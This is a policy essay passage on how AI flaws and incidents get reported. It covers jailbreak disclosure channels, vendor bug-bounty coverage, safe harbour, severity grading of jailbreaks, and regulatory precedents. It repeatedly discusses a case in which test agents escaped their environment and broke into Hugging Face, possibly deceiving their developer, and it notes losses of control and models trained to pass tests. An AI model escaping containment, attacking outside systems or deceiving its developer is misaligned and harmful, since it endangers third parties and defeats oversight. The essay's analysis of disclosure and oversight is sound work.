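Anthropic opened an unpaid channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The company set up the channel after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak, days after launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that this channel is more open than the biological one because of outside pressure, rather than the severity of the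 risk. That is plausible, but biological findings may also be harder to publish safely.

### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists compiled by the research firm Gartner. They searched for each policy on the vendor's website, on bug bounty platforms (which run reward programmes for companies) and through search engines.

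No reporting channel was found at 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them under a formal policy without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

The 36% figure makes the largest developers look worse than they are. Only 8% of companies that supply AI models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science platforms. But a company can have a channel and still refuse the flaws that matter most for safety. The policies that mentioned AI accepted and excluded these types:

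| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to hear about flaws that threatened their own property or their customers' data. Eight excluded other flaws because they saw no demonstrable security impact, seven because they regarded the behaviour as expected, and five on the grounds that researchers could not reproduce it reliably. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a fair test of a security flaw, since the user has not broken into anyone else's account, but it leaves out people the user then harms with the answer.

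Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with public reports of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage may inflate the 41% figure, because journalists can spot misinformation more easily than a quietly repaired security flaw.

Policies also don't always reflect what companies do. The coding company Cursor did not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code. The survey ended in August 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their newest programmes.

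### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Vendors have some reason to be wary of opening their reporting channels to every complaint about a model. A spam filter will sometimes let spam through, so its maker learns very little from a report of one missed email, and much more from a report of a simple way to get any email past the filter. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) tried to adapt software disclosure to products that are expected to make mistakes.

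They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The vendor would have to publish the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document describing the model. The intent covers what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope lists the model's limits, including known problems that the vendor cannot or will not fix within the next year.

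One of their examples is a program that detects malicious files, whose vendor promises a false alarm rate of 0.001, or one in 1,000 harmless files. Suppose a customer reports 30 false alarms. As with reports of drug side effects, interpreting that count requires knowing the number of uses, which here is the number of harmless files scanned. If the customer scanned 100,000, the promised rate allows about 100 false alarms, so the report does not show a flaw. If the customer scanned 3,000, the promised rate allows about three, so the actual rate is ten times what the vendor promised.

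The process has three steps:

1. The vendor checks that the submitted examples support the claim.
2. It decides whether the behaviour falls within the published scope and violates the stated intent.
3. If it rejects the report, the researcher can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel could look at confidential data that the vendor does not want to show the researcher. This would help when a vendor claims that the examples are unrepresentative, because at present an outsider can only believe the claim or dispute it in public.

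This process is weak because the vendor writes the document that the panel uses to judge it. A company could list jailbreaks as a known limitation and then reject every report of one. The listing would warn users, but it would leave researchers with no grounds to contest the rejection. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would extend the scope to any widespread use, even one the vendor never planned for. If millions of people asked a chatbot about their symptoms, the company could not avoid reports about medical advice by leaving medicine off its list of intended uses.

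### One report for several companies

The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so reporting it to one company leaves the others uninformed. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarises a proposal by 34 experts to address this. Researchers would fill in a standard flaw report, developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, and a shared Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected.

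*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up project that built a tool for writing and sending such reports. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from seven fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in one run by MITRE. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the team they needed to know the exact model version and how the user had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

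The next table combines the main fields from the original proposal with details that recipients told the team they needed. The example is invented.

| Field | Example | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model and version, used through the company's app in Canada | To test the same product |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 15:20 | The model may have changed since |
| Description | The prompt, the answer and the steps to repeat them | To reproduce the flaw |
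| Frequency | Worked in 46 of 50 attempts | To tell a pattern from a one-off mistake |
| Policy broken | The developer's ban on weapons advice | To see why the behaviour counts as a flaw |
| Harm | None known, but a malicious user could exploit it | To decide how urgent it is |
| Other systems | Also works on two competitors' models | To decide who else should know |
| Publication | Not yet public | To judge whether attackers may already have it |

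A researcher using the FLARE-AI tool first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, though a thorough report can fill 30. The tool then suggests recipients, such as developers, public databases of AI incidents and the software coordination centre CERT/CC, and the researcher chooses among them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts will review the reports they receive, will arrange disclosure with the affected companies if warranted, and can give the flaw a CVE number.

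Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Their tool could save a lot of this work. But when they released it in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so nobody yet knows whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

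Sharing reports more widely also creates more places they can leak from. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Critics of the EU's reporting rules warned of the same risk with government databases. Longpre and colleagues' tool does not keep reports by default, which protects against a break-in at the tool itself but not at a company that received a working jailbreak.

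### Safe harbour

A researcher who reports a jailbreak often has to admit to breaking the developer's rules, because usage policies forbid seeking harmful output. Terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Cohen and Sherrets warn in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that a broad reading of such terms can deter research. The company could close the researcher's account or sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

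Researchers also face some risk of prosecution. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access to a computer without authorisation, and it is not always clear when breaking a website's rules makes access unauthorised. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research. This greatly helped software researchers, but companies can still sue them.

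Safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who report flaws in good faith, may not cover much AI safety research. IBM's protects people who access a computer solely to test or investigate a "security flaw or vulnerability" and who try to avoid harm (IBM, 2025). A researcher checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is not obviously looking for one. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said that the Justice Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne has asked the department to extend it.

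In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour written for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it;
- exempt researchers from some restrictions in its terms of service;
- support them if someone else makes a claim over authorised research.

Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had signed up. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a bank adopts it and a researcher tests the bank's chatbot, the bank's promise does not bind the developer of the model behind the chatbot.

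Many vendors already offer their own safe harbours. Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But many of those policies exclude jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this may leave unclear whether the safe harbour protects someone who reports one.

A company cannot protect researchers from every law. If a researcher makes an image generator produce child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence may be a crime. The FLARE-AI tool therefore refuses such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

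### A jailbreak and a 90-day deadline

Even a researcher with full legal protection has to decide when to publish. In software, a 90-day deadline before publication seems to make companies fix flaws faster, and publication lets users protect themselves by installing a fix or switching the product off. A jailbreak for weapons advice is different because the potential victims are not the product's users, so they cannot protect themselves in these ways, and publishing the prompt may help an attacker.

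It is also harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed. Google has said full mitigation may be "completely infeasible", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and can sometimes block a whole class using a few examples. Both may be right, since blocking one method does not block others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

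Even a large improvement may leave a model open to a persistent attacker. Suppose a jailbreak worked in 92% of attempts before a repair and works in 3% afterwards. Someone who tries it 50 times still has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), if each attempt is independent and the company does not close the account. Developers and researchers therefore need to agree on what success rate counts as fixed for a deadline to be of much use. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the examples from each accepted report and retesting them regularly, which would also show whether the flaw had returned in a later version of the model.

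Now suppose the same prompt works on models from three companies. After the companies learn of it, company A blocks it on day 12 and company B on day 60, but company C still hasn't blocked it by day 90.

| Rule | What the public learns on day 90 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication after 90 days | The prompt itself | Anyone can use it on company C's model |
| Non-disclosure agreement with company A, which refuses consent | Nothing | Companies B and C may never have heard of it |
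| Limited publication | A general account, without the prompt or the harmful answers | Outsiders cannot repeat the test |

A responsible researcher would be reluctant to publish the full prompt in this case, and company C knows it. The deadline is therefore least believable for the most dangerous flaws, and works better for milder ones. Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who found they could make ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days.

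For dangerous jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer limited publication. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. In the longer term, an independent clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at once and publish how long each model took to fix. This would embarrass slow companies without giving attackers the prompt. The announcement might still encourage people to probe models that haven't been fixed, but so many jailbreaks are available that it would help them little.

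Longpre and Appel would let their coordination centre set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. This is more flexible than a fixed 90-day delay, but if the centre always grants extensions, there is effectively no deadline.

Reporting schemes need an accepted way to tell a dangerous jailbreak from a trivial one. OpenAI, for example, does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that a search engine would find. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help hackers. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. It can change as other tools improve. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw in 2021 would have been serious, but one that did so today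 would rate 0 because scanners already detect the flaw.

The Fable 5 case shows why the comparison with other tools matters. Anthropic tested the reported jailbreak and found that many less capable models, including competitors', could identify the same software flaws without it. On that evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers little new help. But Anthropic was grading a flaw in its own product after the government had restricted access to that product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want outside experts to be able to review such grades.

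Under the draft scale, Anthropic may also raise a jailbreak's rating if no remedy is available in the near term, whereas two vendors in Piao and colleagues' survey cited the lack of a fix as a reason not to accept such reports at all. A developer that refuses them still has the flaw and is less likely to learn that someone has found it.

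## Which precedents carry over to frontier AI

According to California, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that agents being tested had broken into Hugging Face. The drug, chemical and software rules would have treated the same event differently, but each relies on features of its industry that frontier AI may lack.

### One finding under five regimes

Suppose each set of rules covered AI models as it does the products it was written for. Suppose also that whoever had the duty to disclose learned of the break-in on 20 July 2026, the day OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

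The closest drug rule is the one for trials, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Nobody was hurt, but drug law also treats an event as serious if it may need treatment to prevent a grave outcome, and a break-in that the victim has to stop is similar. Deciding whether the event was unexpected would be harder, because the company selling a drug checks whether the label lists the event, while an unreleased model has no system card to check. Sponsors of drug trials give trial doctors a brochure of known risks, and an AI developer could write something similar before testing begins.

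Section 8(e) of the chemicals law fits better, because it covers research and applies even when no one has been injured. Companies need not report what is already public. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI's announcement on 21 July might have removed the duty to report what it disclosed, but not the details it left out.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act would probably put the reporting duty on a different company. As Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The maker of that software might have to report the attack, but the developer of the agents would not, because the Act concerns attacks on a company's products, not attacks by them. Even the software maker's duty is debatable, because the Act covers malicious use and excludes good-faith testing, and here a well-meant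 test led to an attack that no human directed.

Under coordinated disclosure, anyone who knew which flaws the agents had used would tell the makers of the software. Google's Project Zero gave makers seven days before it published a flaw that attackers were already using. Telling the makers would protect other users of the software, but the public might never learn that AI agents had carried out the attack.

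Arnold and Llerena were less certain than California that no duty applied under SB 53. They thought each part of the deception trigger was open to argument. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish their task. The test measured hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception arguably did not apply. The hardest part to satisfy was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since most improvements in a model's abilities raise that risk somewhat. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so their laws would not cover this case if SB 53 did not.

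| Regime | Does the event trigger it? | Who learns first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial rule | Probably | The regulator and everyone testing the product | 4 August |
| Section 8(e) | Yes, except for facts already public | The regulator | 19 August under EPA's guidance |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Perhaps for the maker of the flawed software, probably not for the AI developer | The EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team | 21 July for the early warning |
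| Coordinated disclosure | Yes, for the software flaws, but by custom rather than law | The software's maker, then the public | 27 July for publication |
| SB 53 | No, according to California | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 4 August if it did apply |

Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only once it has established that the event involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe, even though officials need the report to judge those questions. Section 8(e) avoids this problem by requiring a report even when the evidence is incomplete.

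A drug company must investigate any serious, unexpected adverse event that occurs once its drug is on sale, and report anything new it learns. By contrast, LaRoche points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026) that state AI laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could therefore file its report on time without telling officials how hard the test environment was to escape, or whether its instructions had put the agents under pressure to cheat.

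### Seven conditions

A precedent can fit one incident well and still be a poor basis for a law. The next table lists seven conditions that the older schemes rely on.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? | Precedent that weakens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same after testing | Mostly not | Drug trials and labels |
| Standard tests exist | Not yet | The EU's required tests for chemicals |
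| Outsiders can repeat the tests | Only for models they can use | Coordinated disclosure |
| Someone can count harm against use | Yes, if developers supply the figures | Side-effect reports, as a measure of risk |
| The maker can fix flaws | Partly | Publication deadlines |
| A regulator can block sale | Not in the United States | Drug trials and the EU's chemicals law |
| Danger begins at sale | No | Side-effect reports and duties that start at release |

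A patient takes the same compound that the trial tested, but a chatbot's developer may change the model after release, and even an unchanged model can do more with different instructions or tools. In the July test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk hacking. A test result therefore applies to one configuration. Developers could name the configuration they tested, much as software makers number their versions, and retest after large changes, but a customer can still connect a tested model to an untested tool.

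Chemical regulators can require a basic set of tests because toxicologists largely agree on how to run them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no comparable agreement on frontier AI. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and the technology changes too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form. Two developers can therefore both report that a model passed a test for biological risk after measuring different things.

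Coordinated disclosure requires that outsiders be able to test the product. Researchers can test a released chatbot, but they could not have repeated the July test, because it used an unreleased model and testing one requires access from the developer. An outsider who needs the developer's permission is also less free than Project Zero to set a deadline and publish.

Counts of AI incidents, like counts of drug side effects, are hard to interpret when the number of users is unknown. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reports may reflect greater danger, wider use or more attention from journalists. If OpenAI's agents escaped 80 times, the rate would be one in 12,500 over a million test runs, but one in 125 over 10,000 runs. OpenAI presumably knows roughly how many runs there were, but the public does not.

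A government can collect the usage data needed to calculate incident rates, as California does for self-driving cars. It requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions and has records of the miles they drive autonomously, so Abraham and colleagues could calculate collisions per mile. By contrast, the public AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, listed 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, with an average delay of 170 days. An AI developer could likewise report test runs or hours of agent activity alongside its incidents. These are less natural units than miles, because the risk in an hour of agent activity varies greatly between tasks such as writing poems and probing networks.

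AI developers can repair some flaws faster than other software makers can. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, whereas a phone maker has to wait for people to install an update. But blocking one jailbreak leaves others, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Publication deadlines are therefore most useful when the model is hosted and the developer knows how to fix the flaw.

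Drug companies need trials to win approval, but no US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release. A developer that must publish its test results could therefore avoid reporting bad ones by testing less. The federal government reportedly cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5, but only after launch. The threat of removal gives a company some reason to test, though less than a rule against selling a model without test results would.

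A frontier model can do damage before it goes on sale. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Rules that apply only from release would therefore miss some of the most dangerous use. Chemicals are the better comparison here, because PFOA, which DuPont used to make Teflon, reached the company's workers and the plant's neighbours through manufacturing, whether or not they bought the product.

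### How far the drug comparison goes

A drug-style regulator would make developers prove their models safe before release, rather than leaving the public to discover the dangers, but it depends on most of the conditions that don't hold for AI. Another difficulty is that FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which determine whom the company tests it on and what benefit it weighs against the harm. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Ziosi and colleagues observe that established safety standards start with a product's intended use, while frontier developers also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, for which methods are still immature.

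This is a good argument against copying the FDA's approval process, but a weaker one against borrowing its reporting rules. The FDA collects side-effect reports because trials miss some side effects, and reports after release are more useful when the tests before release are less reliable.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) points instead to aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have learned to share information under uncertainty. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) bases its proposal on US rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and dangerous life-sciences research. The life-sciences rules may be the most relevant because they deal with hazards that arise in the laboratory, before there is a product to sell.

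In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start by asking who can use each kind of information. Under their plan, developers would tell only governments about the design of their models and their upcoming training runs. They would share information about dangers, incidents and safeguards with governments, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive its rivals' safety information only if it contributed its own.

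Reciprocity gives companies a reason to join even if no law requires it, and sharing commercial details only with governments makes joining less risky. However, a training technique that makes a model safer may also be a trade secret, so a developer could cite commercial secrecy to withhold a safety finding from other developers. The public would not necessarily learn anything under the plan. Three of the plan's ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind, which may have made them more alert to companies' concerns.

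*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommended a broader mix of published safety information, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and outside testers, and adverse event reporting. It drew lessons from consumer products and energy policy, called its approach "trust but verify", and took no position on particular bills. Existing agencies could act on many of the harms reported, so the state might not need a new AI regulator to use the information.

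SB 53 adopted much of this approach, and the Carnegie report of November 2026, by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, covers how to carry it out. They see the law partly as a way to produce evidence for better laws later, which makes sense only if companies report the events lawmakers need to learn from. Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Tino Cuéllar, now of Anthropic, also worked on both, so they are not independent endorsements of the same idea.

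### A registry of planned evaluations

A clinical trial registry lets readers see when a result is missing. An AI registry could do the same if developers entered each important safety test before running it, along with the model version, the method and the result that would count as dangerous. Readers could then tell whether a system card had left out a test, and would have reason to suspect that the result was bad.

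The developer would also have to state in the entry how many times it planned to run the test. Suppose a model is above the danger threshold, but each run has a 20% chance of placing it below by luck. A developer that runs the test five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one reassuring result, and could publish only that result.

The main objection to registering AI evaluations in advance is that they are much easier to run in private than drug trials. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients, so it is hard to run one secretly before registering it. A developer can run an evaluation over a weekend and then register it only if the result is favorable. Developers also run many exploratory tests, and registering every one would make the important results hard to find and discourage experiments.

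A narrower registry would cover only the tests that a developer commits to in its published safety framework or relies on when deciding to release a model. Auditors could compare the entries with computing records to detect test runs made before registration. The developer could keep sensitive methods confidential by publishing only a hash of the test plan, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and use it later to prove that the plan had not changed.

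Someone would also have to enforce a registry of AI tests. Drug companies began registering trials in large numbers when journals threatened to reject papers on unregistered trials, but AI developers publish their own system cards without needing an editor's approval. Governments and other large customers could refuse to buy models without registered tests, though those that badly want the best model may soon give in. A registry backed by SB 53's existing duty to publish risk assessments would be more dependable than one that relies on customer pressure.

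### Near misses in adverse event reports

A duty to report near misses would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring proof of deception. Kolt and colleagues say developers should report harms that did not materialise as well as those that did, and note that the main public databases contain only actual harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

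Voluntary disclosure may have left out most losses of control at OpenAI. California alleges that the company admitted more than 80 to investigators but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Sceptics fear that disclosure mandates would produce too many useless reports. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that mandates can backfire and expose companies to lawsuits. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. A representative of The Future Society, an AI policy group, replied that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Reports would probably help a company's defence if they showed that it had fixed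 the problem, but hurt it if they showed the same problem repeatedly.

A narrow trigger need not depend on harm. The law could require a report whenever an agent gains access to a computer outside its test environment without permission. An engineer can check whether this happened far more easily than whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This trigger would not cover other near misses, such as a model giving dangerous biological advice to someone who never uses it, so lawmakers would have to write several triggers and revise them. Arnold and Llerena propose giving regulators limited power to do this, since officials may learn little from a kind of event that is surprising in 2026 once they understand it.

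The precedents also suggest keeping routine reports light. Developers could send a brief notice while an incident continues and a full account after resolving it. They could combine less urgent events into periodic reports, as drug companies do with minor side effects. Urgent deadlines would apply only to the most severe cases.

The California Report's version of adverse event reporting covers what happens after a model is deployed, so it would have missed the July attack. Simply copying the drug system for reporting side effects after sale would leave the same gap.

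### Penalty relief for self-reporting

A developer that reports an accident gives lawyers evidence to use against it and may attract more attention than one that keeps quiet. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, citing environmental and financial regulation as models. The best evidence that such protection encourages reporting is EPA's amnesty, which brought in more than 10,000 unreported chemical studies.

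The program also shows the limits of this approach, because DuPont joined and still withheld its 1981 study. A company will find a small, predictable fine for late reporting attractive only if it expects something worse when others discover the truth. For the most damaging findings, it may fear customers and victims more than the regulator.

A promise to reduce fines would offer companies little in California, because SB 53's fines are small and many serious events fall outside the law. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The state also seeks court orders and the surrender of profits, which are more threatening, but reducing fines would not affect those demands.

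Too much protection would also be unfair. If a developer tests dangerous agents carelessly and they destroy a hospital's records, a prompt report should not prevent the hospital from recovering its losses. A narrower protection, like the one in drug law, would reduce the penalty for honesty by stopping a state from treating the report as an admission, but the company would still be responsible for the accident.

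Kolt and colleagues would allow anonymous reports for information shared with rival developers and experts, but not for reports to governments. However, there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the company from the details, and removing those details would make the report less useful.

### A duty to test joined to a duty to report

Section 8(e) requires companies to report the risks they find but not to look for them, which can discourage testing. Kolt and colleagues and Arnold and Llerena both warn that AI developers might respond to a similar duty by testing less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot escape the duty to report by skipping them.

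California's November recommendations go further than SB 53 in this direction. The Governor proposes that the state, rather than each company, set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the plan with Kolt, was one of four experts who advised on the recommendations. Illinois has already enacted a milder requirement, an annual independent audit.

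The main argument against a mandate is that the science is immature. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that AI evaluation lacks rigorous foundations, and a law that specifies today's tests could keep companies running them after they stop being informative. Developers might also train models to pass those tests. The EU's chemicals law is a warning because many companies filed inadequate data under it, even though chemical tests were far better established than AI evaluations are.

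Outside evaluators may not solve this. They sign contracts with the companies they assess, and general-purpose systems are hard to audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have called for standards for independent evaluators. Such standards could govern access, conflicts of interest and record-keeping even before scientists agree on the best test for each danger.

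Testing can also be dangerous, since the Hugging Face attack began as an evaluation of hacking skills. A law that required more of these evaluations without requiring secure places to run them could cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. A duty to test should therefore come with rules on isolation and monitoring, as drug trials come with rules to protect patients.

Lawmakers would have to decide which developers the duty covers. AI laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, but it is as crude a measure of danger as tonnage is for chemicals. A smaller model with the right tools may be riskier than a larger one without them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold. Light minimum requirements for every frontier developer, with more demanding tests for models that show dangerous abilities, would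 make a badly chosen threshold matter less.

### What scandals leave out of the record

The history behind these proposals is a biased sample. Paroxetine, rofecoxib, PFOA and Bhopal attracted lawyers, journalists and researchers because something had gone badly wrong. When companies quietly shared a warning and prevented an accident, usually no lawsuit made the documents public, and historians had little to write about.

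Suppose 100 industries rely on voluntary disclosure. In 90 it works fairly well, and in ten a company hides a danger until people are hurt. Anyone who studies only those ten will conclude that voluntary disclosure always fails. Laws passed after a scandal can look more effective than they are, because companies are often more careful for a while after a disaster and the new law may get the credit.

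Some biases favour voluntary schemes, however. A company that successfully hides a danger never appears in the record, and EPA might not have learned of DuPont's study without Bilott's lawsuit. Mandatory systems also produce records of their own failures. Researchers could measure how often drug companies reported late because the law had set a deadline, and few voluntary schemes allow a similar calculation.

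Comparisons within an industry are less vulnerable to this problem than a collection of famous cases. The studies of Responsible Care compared members with non-members, and the antidepressant studies examined every trial in the FDA's files, whether or not it had caused a scandal. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare developers' disclosures with complete records of their tests, including the uneventful ones, but only the developers currently hold those records.
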